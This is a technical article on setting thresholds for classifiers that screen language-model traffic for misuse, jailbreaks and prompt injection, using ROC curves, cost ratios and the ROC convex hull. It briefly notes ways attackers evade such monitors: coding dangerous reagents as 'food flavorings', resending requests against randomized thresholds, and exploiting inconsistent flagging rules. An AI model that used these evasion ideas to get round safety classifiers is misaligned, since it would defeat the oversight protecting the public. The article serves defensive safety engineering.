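# Choosing operating thresholds for AI misuse classifiers with the ROC convex hull

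## How a threshold trades missed misuse against blocked legitimate use

Companies that offer large language models screen the traffic for misuse: requests for help with weapons or computer intrusion, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, to hijack it). Harm classifiers do much of this screening. A harm classifier is a model, often far smaller than the one it guards, that gives each item a score, with a higher score meaning a closer resemblance to misuse. Someone has to pick a threshold, the score at or above which the system acts. In practice, any threshold lets some misuse through and blocks some legitimate work. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones from people such as nurses and security engineers.

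Doctors faced this tradeoff long before language models existed, when they decided which blood value counts as a positive test. The standard tool for studying it, the ROC curve, has long been used in signal detection and medical diagnosis (Fawcett, 2003, *ROC Graphs*). The ROC convex hull, which comes from the same tradition, narrows the candidates to the thresholds that could do the least overall harm for some combination of how harmful each type of error is and how often misuse occurs.

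### What a classifier scores and what a flag sets off

A misuse classifier may score a user's prompt, the model's response, the two together, or text that an agent picks up while working. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes an open classifier with separate outputs for requests and responses. Each gets 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per category of harm, and by default the classifier flags an item if any score reaches 0.5.

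A classifier that judges a response on its own can miss misuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of attackers who had a model refer to dangerous reagents as "food flavorings". The response looks harmless without the prompt that set up the code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt first and then keeps assessing the response in light of that prompt as the model writes it.

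With agents, much of the text comes from neither the user nor the model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag. The concern there is mostly what the user intends. In prompt injection the user is the victim, and Anthropic checks for it by running a probe on tool results before the agent sees them.

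How to interpret a published error rate depends on the unit being scored. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) score every token (a word or piece of a word) and raise a flag at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold. With the threshold calibrated to flag at most 5% of benign traces (whole agent sessions), their classifier catches 93.1% of harmful chunks (single requests, actions or explanations), so the two percentages use different units. A classifier also has many more chances to raise a false alarm in a long session than in a short one, so the rate per session is a poor guide to the rate per message.

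What happens after a flag varies a good deal:

- The system refuses, or hands the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with some cybersecurity and biology requests.
- It pauses and looks again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that halt the text streaming to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is in fact harmful.
- It escalates to a slower and more accurate classifier, an arrangement under which Cunningham and colleagues sent about 5.5% of a month's traffic to the second stage and refused 0.05%.
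- It passes the case to people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) has trained staff read the flagged conversation in context and then dismiss it, escalate it or ban the account, with a right of appeal.

How serious a false positive is depends largely on the action that follows. An unnecessary second look uses some computing and may cause a short delay. An unnecessary refusal leaves someone without an answer, and someone banned unnecessarily may lose their work. One classifier can therefore sensibly have a low threshold for escalating and a high one for blocking. Ovalle and colleagues suggest different thresholds and review actions for different kinds of harm.

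### The rates and the curve

Every scored item is either harmful or legitimate, and the system either flags it or lets it pass. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items the system flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate items it flags. Each threshold produces one pair of these rates, called its operating point.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. Fawcett builds one from ten positive and ten negative items. When the threshold is above every score, the system flags nothing, so both rates are zero and the curve starts at the bottom left. As the threshold falls, each newly flagged positive item moves the curve up a step and each newly flagged negative item moves it a step to the right, until the system flags everything and both rates equal 1. A good classifier's curve rises steeply before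 it moves far to the right, while the curve for random guessing follows the diagonal.

This curve depends only on the order of the scores. A score of 0.5 need not mean a 50% chance of harm, and there is no special reason to use 0.5 as the threshold. In Fawcett's example, a threshold of 0.5 classifies 60% of the items correctly, while a threshold of 0.54 classifies 70% correctly. Ovalle and colleagues treat their default of 0.5 as a starting point and advise teams to choose thresholds using a labelled sample of the teams' own conversations.

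The scores must be spread out enough for a threshold to separate them. When the same team derived scores from the verdicts of large reasoning models, the scores bunched near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold to flag fewer safe items also meant missing many real violations.

The base rate is the share of all screened items that are harmful, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. TPR depends only on harmful items and FPR only on legitimate ones, so, as Fawcett points out, the ROC curve does not change when the base rate does. Precision depends on both groups, so it changes with the base rate even if the classifier and the kinds of item it screens stay the same.

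### An invented provider

Suppose a provider screens 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful and 9,999,900 are legitimate. Its classifier can run at five thresholds, from T1, which requires the highest score and flags the fewest exchanges, down to T5. These numbers are hypothetical, and later sections use them too.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges missed | Legitimate exchanges flagged (approx.) | Precision |
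|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.0002 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 2,000 | 2.4% |
| T2 | 0.0005 | 0.58 | 58 | 42 | 5,000 | 1.1% |
| T3 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| T4 | 0.005 | 0.88 | 88 | 12 | 50,000 | 0.18% |
| T5 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 95 | 5 | 200,000 | 0.05% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is useless here. A provider that switched the classifier off would be wrong about 100 exchanges in 10 million, for an accuracy of 99.999%. T3 catches four-fifths of the misuse but errs on about 10,020 exchanges, for an accuracy of 99.90%. Tuning for accuracy would therefore favor having no classifier. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett give a milder example, a 999 to 1 imbalance, where always guessing the common class is right 99.9% of the time. Accuracy also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which Provost and Fawcett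 doubt is true in any real domain.

Precision can be much lower than a small FPR suggests. At T3, the FPR is 0.001, so the system leaves 999 of every 1,000 legitimate exchanges alone. But each day it flags about 10,000 legitimate exchanges and only 80 harmful ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.8%, with 125 false alarms for each real case. If people had to read every flagged exchange at two minutes each, they would need about 336 hours a day.

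A short formula shows what drives this:

harmful flags ÷ false alarms = (TPR ÷ FPR) × (harmful items ÷ legitimate items)

The classifier performs reasonably well at T3, where its TPR is 800 times its FPR, but legitimate exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 99,999 to 1, so most of its flags are false. At the same TPR, it would need an FPR of about 8 in a million, 125 times lower than T3's, for half of its flags to be correct. Raising the TPR would hardly help, because even perfect detection at T3's FPR would raise precision to only about 1%.

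Axelsson described the same problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He considered a small network where 2 in 100,000 log records show signs of an intrusion. If a detector caught every intrusion at an FPR of 0.1%, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. He expected the security officer to learn to ignore all the alarms, including the real ones, and thought most operators would lose trust in a detector even if half its alarms were real.

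Prompt injection detectors show the same drop in precision. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, raising the number of benign inputs per attack from 9 to 999 lowers one model's precision from 0.893 to 0.070 and another's from 0.813 to 0.038, with the models and their thresholds unchanged.

Precision also depends on the make-up of the legitimate traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranks sessions fairly well (the area under its ROC curve is 0.879, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). When 2% of sessions are attacks, it gives 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision is 0.117 if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 0.039 if they are all "hard negatives", harmless cases that are easy to mistake for attacks. A precision figure therefore means little without knowing both the base rate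 and the kind of legitimate traffic.

Evaluators have responded by reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of injection detectors for agents, uses 1% because a system that screens every tool output sees far more benign outputs than injected ones. Ovalle and colleagues use 5%. On the invented provider's traffic, those rates would produce about 100,000 and 500,000 false alarms a day. The same thresholds might well flag less in deployment, since benchmarks often contain harder legitimate items than ordinary traffic does. But the FPRs usually tested are still far higher than a provider with rare misuse would want for blocking.

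### Putting a cost on both errors

Low precision is no proof that a threshold is bad. T1 has three times the precision of T3, and it misses 30 more harmful exchanges every day. Whether sparing about 8,000 legitimate users is worth those 30 misses depends on how bad each error is. The cost ratio, R, expresses this as the cost of one missed harmful item divided by the cost of one false positive. Provost and Fawcett combine it with the rates and the base rate into an expected cost for each item screened:

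**expected cost = base rate × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × FPR × cost of a false positive**

The left-hand term is the average damage from misuse that gets through, and the right-hand term is the average damage from flagging legitimate work. The formula treats correct decisions as harmless and every miss as equally damaging. This is a significant simplification, because one missed exchange may be a teenager's prank and another a step towards a weapon.

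Suppose a false positive counts as a loss of 1 unit and a miss as a loss of 1,000, so that R is 1,000. T1's daily loss is 50 × 1,000 for its misses plus 2,000 for its false positives, or 52,000. T3's is 20 × 1,000 plus 10,000, or 30,000, so T3 is the better choice. If R is 100 instead, T1's loss is 7,000 and T3's is 12,000, so T1 is better. The choice switches to T1 in the same way if R stays at 1,000 and the number of harmful exchanges falls from 100 a day to 10. When misuse is rare, the best threshold depends almost entirely on the product of R and the base rate, so a provider that misjudges either one by a factor of ten can choose the wrong threshold.

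Anthropic acted on a very high R when it launched Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing that this would hurt many legitimate users, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. It later cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Raising the threshold could have achieved the same cut, but the classifier would have missed more misuse. Anthropic instead rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should catch, retrained it, and checked that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research requests. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along an existing ROC curve, whereas a better classifier has a better curve, on which fewer false positives need not mean more misses. Choosing a threshold therefore comes after improving the classifier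 as far as is currently possible.

A provider can choose a threshold in four main ways. The first is to minimise expected cost by taking the threshold on the ROC convex hull with the lowest total, which requires at least rough estimates of the cost ratio and the base rate. The second is to set a false positive budget, a ceiling on the FPR, and catch as much misuse as it allows. Provost and Fawcett call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion, and it assumes that the FPR measured in testing will hold on live traffic. The third, for a provider unsure of its numbers, is to pick the threshold that does best under the worst combination of costs and base rate it considers possible, so the result depends on how widely it draws that range. The fourth is to treat the choice as a game against attackers who will adapt to the threshold, which requires a believable account of what they want, what they can find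 out and how much money or effort another attempt takes.

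## Choosing the threshold with the lowest expected cost: the ROC convex hull

A provider needs the cost ratio R and the base rate to find the threshold with the lowest expected cost, but it will rarely know either one well. The ROC convex hull lets it rule out some thresholds before estimating either, because it identifies those that never have the lowest expected cost, whatever the cost ratio and base rate. Provost and Fawcett developed the method for problems such as fraud detection, where costs shift with staffing and the amount of fraud changes from month to month.

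In the running example, T2 is one such threshold, because no value of R makes it the best choice. Moving from T1 to T2 catches 8 more harmful exchanges a day and flags about 3,000 more legitimate ones, or 375 for each extra catch, so the move is worthwhile only if R is above 375. Moving from T2 to T3 catches another 22 and flags about 5,000 more legitimate exchanges, or 227 for each extra catch, so that move is worthwhile whenever R is above 227. A provider for which T2 is better than T1 should therefore go on to T3, and a provider for which T3 is worse than T2 should stay at T1.

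### Lines of equal cost

With one false positive as the unit of cost, the expected cost formula becomes:

base rate × R × (1 − TPR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Take two operating points, A and B, where B has the higher FPR and the higher TPR. They cost the same when the misuse that B prevents is worth exactly as much as the false positives that B adds:

base rate × R × (TPR of B − TPR of A) = (1 − base rate) × (FPR of B − FPR of A)

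Rearranging this gives the slope of the line through A and B on the ROC plot:

**slope = (TPR of B − TPR of A) ÷ (FPR of B − FPR of A) = (1 − base rate) ÷ (base rate × R)**

Provost and Fawcett call a line with this slope an iso-performance line, because every point on it has the same expected cost. For a given R and base rate, these lines are parallel. Lines with a lower expected cost lie further up and to the left, because each line meets the TPR axis at a height of 1 − expected cost ÷ (base rate × R).

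For the invented provider, with a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and R at 1,000, the slope is almost exactly 100. The lines through T1, T2, T3 and T4 meet the axis at 0.48, 0.53, 0.70 and 0.38, so T3 has the lowest expected cost of the four. The lines get steeper when misuse is rarer or R is lower, which favours strict thresholds on the left of the plot, and flatter in the opposite cases, which favours thresholds that flag more.

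### Why a point below the hull is never the cheapest

The hull is the upper boundary of the smallest convex region containing every available operating point, including "flag nothing" at (0, 0) and "flag everything" at (1, 1). It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the points.

Let X be an operating point below the hull. The hull has a point P directly above X, with the same FPR and a higher TPR. P therefore has a lower expected cost than X, provided that some misuse occurs and that a miss costs something. If P is not itself a vertex, it lies on a straight edge between two vertices. Expected cost is a linear function of the two rates, so the cost at P is a weighted average of the costs at those vertices. At least one of them therefore costs no more than P, and so less than X.

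Provost and Fawcett prove the same result by following the iso-performance line through X until it meets the hull. Conversely, every vertex has the lowest expected cost under some conditions, namely those whose iso-performance slope falls between the slopes of the edges on either side of it.

The proof covers only the operating points a provider has. It also assumes the two rates at each point are known, though in practice a team estimates them from a finite test set.

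### Building the hull

With a labelled set of harmful and legitimate items, a team can build the hull for one classifier as follows:

1. Plot the ROC curve, entering items with equal scores together, since no threshold can separate them.
2. Add the points (0, 0) and (1, 1).
3. Work from left to right, calculating the slope from each point to the next. Wherever a slope is steeper than the one before it, delete the point where the two meet, join its neighbours, and recheck the slope just before the new join.
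4. Stop when the slopes only fall from left to right. The remaining points are the vertices.
5. Calculate the iso-performance slope for the chosen R and base rate, and take the vertex whose left-hand edge is steeper than that slope and whose right-hand edge is flatter.

In the running example, the slopes at step 3 are 2,500, 267, 440, 20, 4.67 and 0.051. The rise from 267 to 440 shows that T2 lies in a dent. Deleting it leaves a single edge from T1 to T3 with a slope of 375. (That this equals the number of false positives per extra catch between T1 and T2 is a coincidence.) The hull then has five edges:

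| Edge | Slope | Extra harmful exchanges caught per day | Extra legitimate exchanges flagged per day (approx.) | Break-even R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing to T1 | 2,500 | 50 | 2,000 | 40 |
| T1 to T3 | 375 | 30 | 8,000 | 267 |
| T3 to T4 | 20 | 8 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| T4 to T5 | 4.67 | 7 | 150,000 | 21,400 |
| T5 to flag everything | 0.051 | 5 | 9.8 million | 1.96 million |

The break-even R is the number of extra false positives for each extra catch. A provider should keep lowering its threshold as long as it would accept that many false positives for one more catch.

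The same procedure works for several classifiers at once, with all their points on one plot. A new classifier can be ignored unless it pushes the hull outwards somewhere. Different classifiers often supply different parts of the hull. Provost and Fawcett report that, in tests with Ron Kohavi on ten standard datasets, a single classifier was best under all conditions on only one dataset. On another, two learning methods swapped first place three times as the slope increased. A provider may therefore need at least a rough idea of R and the base rate before it can say which of two harm classifiers is better.

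### Reading off the cheapest threshold

At the provider's base rate, T1 has the lowest expected cost when R is between 40 and 267, T3 between 267 and 5,000, T4 between 5,000 and about 21,400, and T5 between about 21,400 and about 1.96 million. The provider would do better to switch the classifier off if R is below 40, and to block everything if R is above 1.96 million, which is close to what Anthropic did with biology queries when it launched Claude Fable 5.

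At an R of 1,000, T3 costs 30,000 units a day, T2 costs 47,000, T1 costs 52,000 and T4 costs 62,000. T2 lies below the hull but has the second-lowest cost, so a threshold below the hull is not necessarily a bad one. T5 catches 95% of misuse but costs 205,000, more than twice the 100,000 for having no classifier. It would therefore do more harm than good if the provider really values a miss at 1,000 false positives.

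A change in how common misuse is changes the slope but not the classifier or its hull. If misuse becomes ten times as common, the slope falls from 100 to 10, and T4 becomes the best choice, with an expected cost of about 170,000 units a day compared with 210,000 for T3. If misuse becomes a tenth as common, the slope rises to 1,000, which is why the best choice moved to T1 in the earlier calculation.

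The thresholds for escalating and for blocking can be far apart. Suppose the provider sends flagged exchanges to a second, more careful check instead of blocking them, and this does a hundredth as much harm to a legitimate user. R then rises from 1,000 to 100,000, and T5 becomes the right threshold for escalation, as long as the second check reliably recognises the misuse it receives. The provider could keep T3 as its threshold for immediate blocking.

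Some people find it easier to plot cost directly. For the invented provider, T1's daily cost is 50R + 2,000, T2's is 42R + 5,000 and T3's is 20R + 10,000. Each is a straight line when plotted against R, and the best threshold at any R is the one with the lowest line. T2's line is never the lowest, though it comes closest at an R of 267, where T2 costs 16,200 and T1 and T3 both cost about 15,300. The points that define the ROC convex hull are the ones whose cost lines are lowest at some R. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) illustrates this correspondence for medical predictions, using a relative cost between 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis.

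When some misses are worse than others, Provost and Fawcett suggest counting an item several times if an error on it is several times as bad. Suppose 99 of the provider's 100 daily harmful exchanges have a cost ratio of 100, and one has a cost ratio of 100,000. The average R is about 1,100, close to the value used above. But that one exchange accounts for 91% of the total harm at stake, so the weighted curve mostly measures how well each threshold catches exchanges of that kind. The weighted hull could look quite different from the unweighted one. A provider with few test examples of the severe kind would know little about its shape.

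### The hull as a calibration method

On a smooth ROC curve, the slope at a given threshold equals the likelihood ratio of that score, which is how many times as likely a harmful item is to receive the score as a legitimate one. According to *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026), the best cutoff is the score at which this ratio equals the slope of the iso-performance line. There is only one such score if the ratio always increases with the score.

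The ROC curve from real test data is jagged, but its hull can be interpreted the same way. The edge from T1 to T3 covers 30% of harmful exchanges and 0.08% of legitimate ones, so scores in that band are 375 times as common among harmful exchanges as among legitimate ones.

Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC convex hull*, give a formula that turns such a slope into a probability:

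probability of harm = (slope × odds) ÷ (1 + slope × odds)

Here the odds are the number of harmful items divided by the number of legitimate ones. For the band between T1 and T3, the formula gives 0.37%, which matches a direct count of 30 harmful exchanges among about 8,030. To minimise expected cost, the provider flags any item whose probability of harm is above 1 ÷ (1 + R), which is about 0.1% when R is 1,000. The band between T1 and T3 is above this level and the band between T3 and T4, at 0.02%, is below it, so the provider again chooses T3, this time without having to draw a line.

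Calibration means converting raw scores into probabilities. One widely used method, isotonic regression, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of harm. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil prove that its standard algorithm, "pool adjacent violators", produces the same groups of items as the hull.

Their example has 15 items, nine positive and six negative. The algorithm first gives each positive item a probability of 1 and each negative item a probability of 0. Whenever a lower-scoring item or group has a higher probability than the one just above it, the algorithm pools the two and gives every item in the pool their average probability. For instance, the item that scores 0.7 is negative, and the next three, which score 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, are positive, so the algorithm pools the four and gives each a probability of 3/4. It repeats this until the probabilities never rise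 as the scores fall, and ends with six groups at 1, 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 0. Each group corresponds to one edge of the hull. The negative item at 0.7 had made a dent in the ROC curve, and pooling removed the dent, just as deleting T2 did.

A team that has calibrated its classifier by isotonic regression already has the convex hull of its ROC curve. Berta, Bach and Jordan prove that isotonic regression preserves this hull, so the team loses nothing by calibrating.

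However, the calibrated probabilities depend on the mix of items in the data. The formula gives the band between T1 and T3 a 99.7% probability of harm on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and legitimate exchanges, but only 0.37% on the provider's live traffic. A team that applied the 0.1% cutoff to the uncorrected test probabilities would flag nearly everything, because even the exchanges below T5 would have a probability of almost 5%. Working with slopes avoids this mistake, because the team applies the base rate separately at the end.

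### When R and the base rate are rough estimates

A provider that can give only ranges for R and the base rate can convert them to a range of slopes and find which vertices are best for slopes in that range. In an example from Provost and Fawcett, legitimate cases outnumber the others by 5 to 1, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20, and a miss costs between $200 and $250, so the slope lies between 0.2 and 0.5. One classifier is best across that whole range, so more precise cost estimates are unnecessary. For a wider range of slopes, from 0.5 to 3, three different classifiers are each best for part of the range.

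In the running example, T3 is best for any slope between 20 and 375. Suppose the provider believes that R is between 500 and 2,000 and that misuse makes up between 1 in 150,000 and 1 in 50,000 exchanges. The slope is then between 25 and 300, so T3 is best throughout. If R could be anywhere from 500 to 3,000 and the base rate anywhere from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 50,000, the slope runs from about 17 to 400. Any of T1, T3 and T4 could then be best, so a better estimate would be worth having.

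The provider might instead assign probabilities to different values of R. *Partial VOROS* (2025) evaluates a policy that picks a separate threshold for each cost ratio, excluding any that break set limits on precision or the number of flags, and averages the resulting cost over the range of ratios. The calculation is easier for a provider that has to run a single threshold, because expected cost is linear in R when the base rate is fixed. A threshold's average cost is therefore its cost at the average R.

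An unlikely but extreme value of R can change that average a lot. If a provider is 99% sure that R is 1,000 but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is a million, the average is about 11,000, and the best threshold moves from T3 to T4. The choice then depends mostly on a small probability that nobody can estimate well. Anyone who takes catastrophic misuse seriously will face this problem, and the hull doesn't solve it.

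### Mixing two thresholds

Points between two vertices on a hull edge do not correspond to any single threshold, but a provider can reach them by mixing, which means choosing at random between the two vertices' thresholds for each item. Provost and Fawcett describe this as flipping a weighted coin.

To reach an FPR of 0.0005 in the running example, the provider would use T3 for 37.5% of exchanges and T1 for the rest. The TPR is then 0.50 + 0.375 × 0.30, or 0.6125. T2 has the same FPR but a TPR of only 0.58, so mixing catches about three more harmful exchanges a day with no more false positives. Both thresholds flag every exchange scoring above T1 and pass every exchange scoring below T3, so in effect the provider flags a random 37.5% of the exchanges in between.

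Minimising expected cost never requires mixing, because one end of an edge always has an expected cost no higher than that of any point along it. Mixing becomes useful when the provider has some other aim. Provost and Fawcett prove that for any measure that never gets worse as TPR rises or FPR falls, some point on the hull does at least as well as every available classifier, but that point may lie partway along an edge. The usual reason to mix is a limit on the FPR. If a provider with a false positive budget of 0.0005 does not mix, T2 is its best option after all.

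There are good reasons not to mix. Two users who send the same request could get different answers, which is hard to explain to the one who was blocked. Mixing also affects attackers differently, because they can resend a request.

### A worked case from intrusion detection

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied this kind of analysis to a problem very like misuse screening. They took an ROC curve with five operating points, similar to that of a Columbia University detector from a 1998 evaluation run for the US defence research agency DARPA, and assumed that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a response to a false alarm. They then worked out the base rates at which each operating point is cheapest:

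| FPR | TPR | Intrusions per million sessions for which it is cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | – | below 0.067 |
| 0.00002 | 0.60 | 0.067 to 1 |
| 0.00005 | 0.66 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.00007 | 0.68 | 2 to 3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.70 | 3 to 5 |
| 0.00015 | 0.72 | 5 to 7,100 |
| Treat every session as an intrusion | – | above 7,100 |

(The boundaries at 3 and 5 follow from applying the slope formula to their operating points.)

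The evaluation simulated traffic on an Air Force network, with 43 intrusion attempts among 660,000 sessions in a day, or about 65 per million. At that rate, the best point has an FPR of 0.00015 and a TPR of 0.72. Over the day, the detector would catch about 31 of the 43 attempts and raise about 99 false alarms. The total expected cost would be equivalent to about 6,100 false alarms, or 0.009 per session, compared with a total of 21,500 for ignoring every alarm.

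The same operating point would still have the lowest expected cost if the true base rate were a thirteenth of the estimate or a hundred times larger. Much of this robustness comes from the lack of alternatives. The detector has no setting between catching 72% of intrusions and flagging every session as an intrusion, so one point covers a very wide range of conditions. At the other end of the curve, where the points lie close together, a twofold change in the base rate can change which point is best. A harm classifier with thousands of possible thresholds would have many vertices, each optimal over a narrow range. Its best threshold would shift with every revision of the estimates, but usually only a little way along the curve, and using a neighbouring vertex would add little to the expected cost.

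The example relies on a simulated day with a known number of attacks, but a language model provider doesn't know how many attacks its own traffic contains.

### Beating the hull by combining classifiers

Ulvila and Gaffney also criticise the hull as "an insufficient guide" to using several detectors, because it follows only one detector at a time. Suppose a network has two detectors with identical curves that make their errors independently. Their hull is the same as the hull of one detector, which suggests that the second adds nothing. But responding when either one raises an alarm cuts the expected cost from 0.009 to less than 0.003. Even a second detector that is worse at every point on the curve lowers the expected cost to about 0.005.

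Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, found the best way to combine classifiers' yes-or-no outputs. Two classifiers have four possible results: both flag an item, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The method calculates a likelihood ratio for each result, which is the share of harmful items that produce that result divided by the share of legitimate items that do. It flags items with the highest-ratio result first and works down, flagging only a random share of items with the last result if necessary to reach a particular FPR. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem in statistics, no other rule based on the same outputs has a higher TPR at the same FPR.

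In one example from Barreno and colleagues, the likelihood ratio is 3.75 when only the first classifier fires and 3.25 when both fire. The strictest useful rule is therefore to flag an item when the first classifier fires and the second does not, even though the second is better than chance on its own. They also prove that when the classifiers' errors are independent, the rules "flag if both fire" and "flag if either fires" always lie strictly above the hull of the separate classifiers.

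Even a single classifier can achieve a higher TPR than its own hull at the same FPR if its curve has a dent. In the running example, exchanges that score between T2 and T3 are more likely to be harmful than those that score between T1 and T2, although their scores are lower. A provider could flag exchanges that score above T1 or between T2 and T3, and pass the rest. This rule would have an FPR of 0.0007 and a TPR of 0.72, while the hull reaches a TPR of only 0.6875 at that FPR. The rule would have the lowest expected cost for R between 227 and 375.

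Few providers should want to use it, because they would block some requests while passing others that look more suspicious. An attacker who noticed this could get through by making a request look more suspicious. The dent may also be an accident of a small test set, and then the advantage would disappear on new traffic. Barreno and colleagues show that when a single classifier's likelihood ratios increase with its scores, so that its curve has no dents, the hull is already optimal.

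Combining several classifiers raises a much stronger objection, but the proof still holds. Provost and Fawcett show that the hull does at least as well as any classifier the provider has, and a combination of two classifiers is itself a classifier. Ulvila and Gaffney's own remedy is to calculate the operating points for flagging when both detectors fire and for flagging when either one does, add them to the plot, and take the hull of all the points. When they do this for two different detectors, the point they had chosen for the single detector, with a TPR of 0.72, falls below the new hull. A provider with two harm classifiers should therefore plot the combinations before it picks a threshold for either one.

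How much it would gain is uncertain. The figures from Ulvila and Gaffney assume independent errors, and two harm classifiers trained on similar jailbreaks probably miss many of the same attacks. A provider can measure the combined rates directly, but it then needs enough harmful examples for each combination of outputs, and the number of combinations doubles with every added classifier. Barreno and colleagues could handle 20 classifiers within a minute and estimated that 40 would take almost a year and a half, but a provider with two or three classifiers would run short of harmful examples long before computing time became a problem.

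### How developers of harm classifiers choose thresholds now

No one appears to have published a case of using the ROC convex hull to set the threshold of a language-model harm classifier. Using it this way is a proposal, supported by a general proof and by examples from neighbouring fields such as intrusion detection. Developers do use related methods, some of which contain an unstated cost ratio.

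*AlignTree* (2025), which describes a jailbreak detector, selects thresholds by their F-score, which combines precision with TPR. The parameter β sets how much weight TPR gets. Choosing the threshold with the highest F-score is equivalent to minimising expected cost with an R of (1 + β²) ÷ F − 1, where F is the highest score achieved. R therefore depends on how well the classifier performs and on the share of harmful items in the test set, not on how bad misuse is. With β at 1, the invented provider would choose T5 on a test set that is half harmful, which implies an R of about 1.1. On its live traffic it would choose T1, which implies an R of about 42.

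The closest published method comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false positives among harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The first two weights give an iso-performance slope of 10 for ordinary traffic against attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, each one combines a cost with a frequency. A slope of 10 would mean an R of about 10,000 if 1 request in 100,000 were an attack, and about 100 if 1 in 1,000 were. Stating R and the frequency of attacks separately would let others check both numbers and see how the threshold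 should move if attacks became more common.

In an earlier version of their work, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but they raised it to 5 because the probes were missing far too many. For the probe they used in most of their experiments, the change cut misses on short attack prompts from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false positives on ordinary short prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%. The weights also determined which of 100 training runs they kept, so the threshold was not the only thing that changed. A hull would have shown them the available tradeoffs before they chose any weights.

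The same team did use a convex hull for a different decision, which was how many uncertain cases a probe should pass to a full language model. Each pair of cutoffs gave a point on a plot of computing cost against error. The team took the lower hull of these points and noted that a provider could reach any point along it by choosing at random between two settings. The best combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone while sending about 8% of cases to Flash, although the error bars were wide. This result from real harm classifiers gives some support to the advice to plot combinations before choosing a threshold.

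## Capping false positives and catching as much as the cap allows

Minimising expected cost becomes difficult when nobody can put a believable figure on R, and for catastrophic misuse that is the usual situation. A provider can get round this by setting a false positive budget and following the Neyman–Pearson rule:

**choose the highest TPR for which the FPR is no higher than the budget**

With a single classifier, the team scores a large sample of legitimate traffic and lowers the threshold until the share of the sample scoring at or above it reaches the budget. In the running example, a budget of 0.1% leads to T3, which catches 80% of misuse, and a budget of 0.5% leads to T4, which catches 88%. The team needs harmful examples only to measure how much misuse the threshold catches and to choose between classifiers. Provost and Fawcett plot three classifiers, each the best under a different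 FPR limit, so a provider that changes its budget may have to change its classifier too.

### The case for a cap

The rule doesn't require the provider to put a price on a catastrophe or know the base rate of misuse. FPR depends only on legitimate items, so the threshold stays the same when misuse becomes more or less common. If misuse became ten times more or less common, a provider minimising cost with R at 1,000 would move away from T3, but a provider with a 0.1% cap on FPR would stay there.

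People outside the safety team can also judge a cap on false positives. A product manager can ask customers whether they would accept having one in every 1,000 legitimate requests refused, but would struggle to say how many such refusals are as bad as failing to block one step towards a weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat a low false positive rate as a condition for deploying a safeguard, because refusals frustrate legitimate users.

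Another advantage is that the provider can watch the budget on live traffic. Misuse is so rare in the running example that nearly every flag is false. T3 flags about 10,080 exchanges a day, or 0.1008% of the total, which is almost identical to its FPR of 0.1%. The provider can read that figure from its logs without labelling anything. It has no such check on the TPR, because the misuse it misses leaves no flag to count. (Proving before launch, from a finite test set, that a threshold meets a very small budget is harder.)

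### Limits on reviewers' time

When flags go to human reviewers, the limit is the number they can read in a day, and hiring more people takes time. If they can read K flags, the provider looks for the highest TPR that satisfies:

TPR × harmful items + FPR × legitimate items ≤ K

Suppose the invented provider has 21 reviewers, who each work eight hours a day and spend two minutes on each flag. Together they can read about 5,000 flags a day. T1 produces 2,050 flags, T2 about 5,060 and T3 about 10,080, so T1 is the lowest threshold within their capacity, and it catches 50 harmful exchanges. If the reviewers also read a random 37% of the exchanges that score between T1 and T3, they use their full capacity and catch 61. Provost and Fawcett prove that for any number of cases to be reviewed, some point on the hull gives the best set that the known classifiers can supply.

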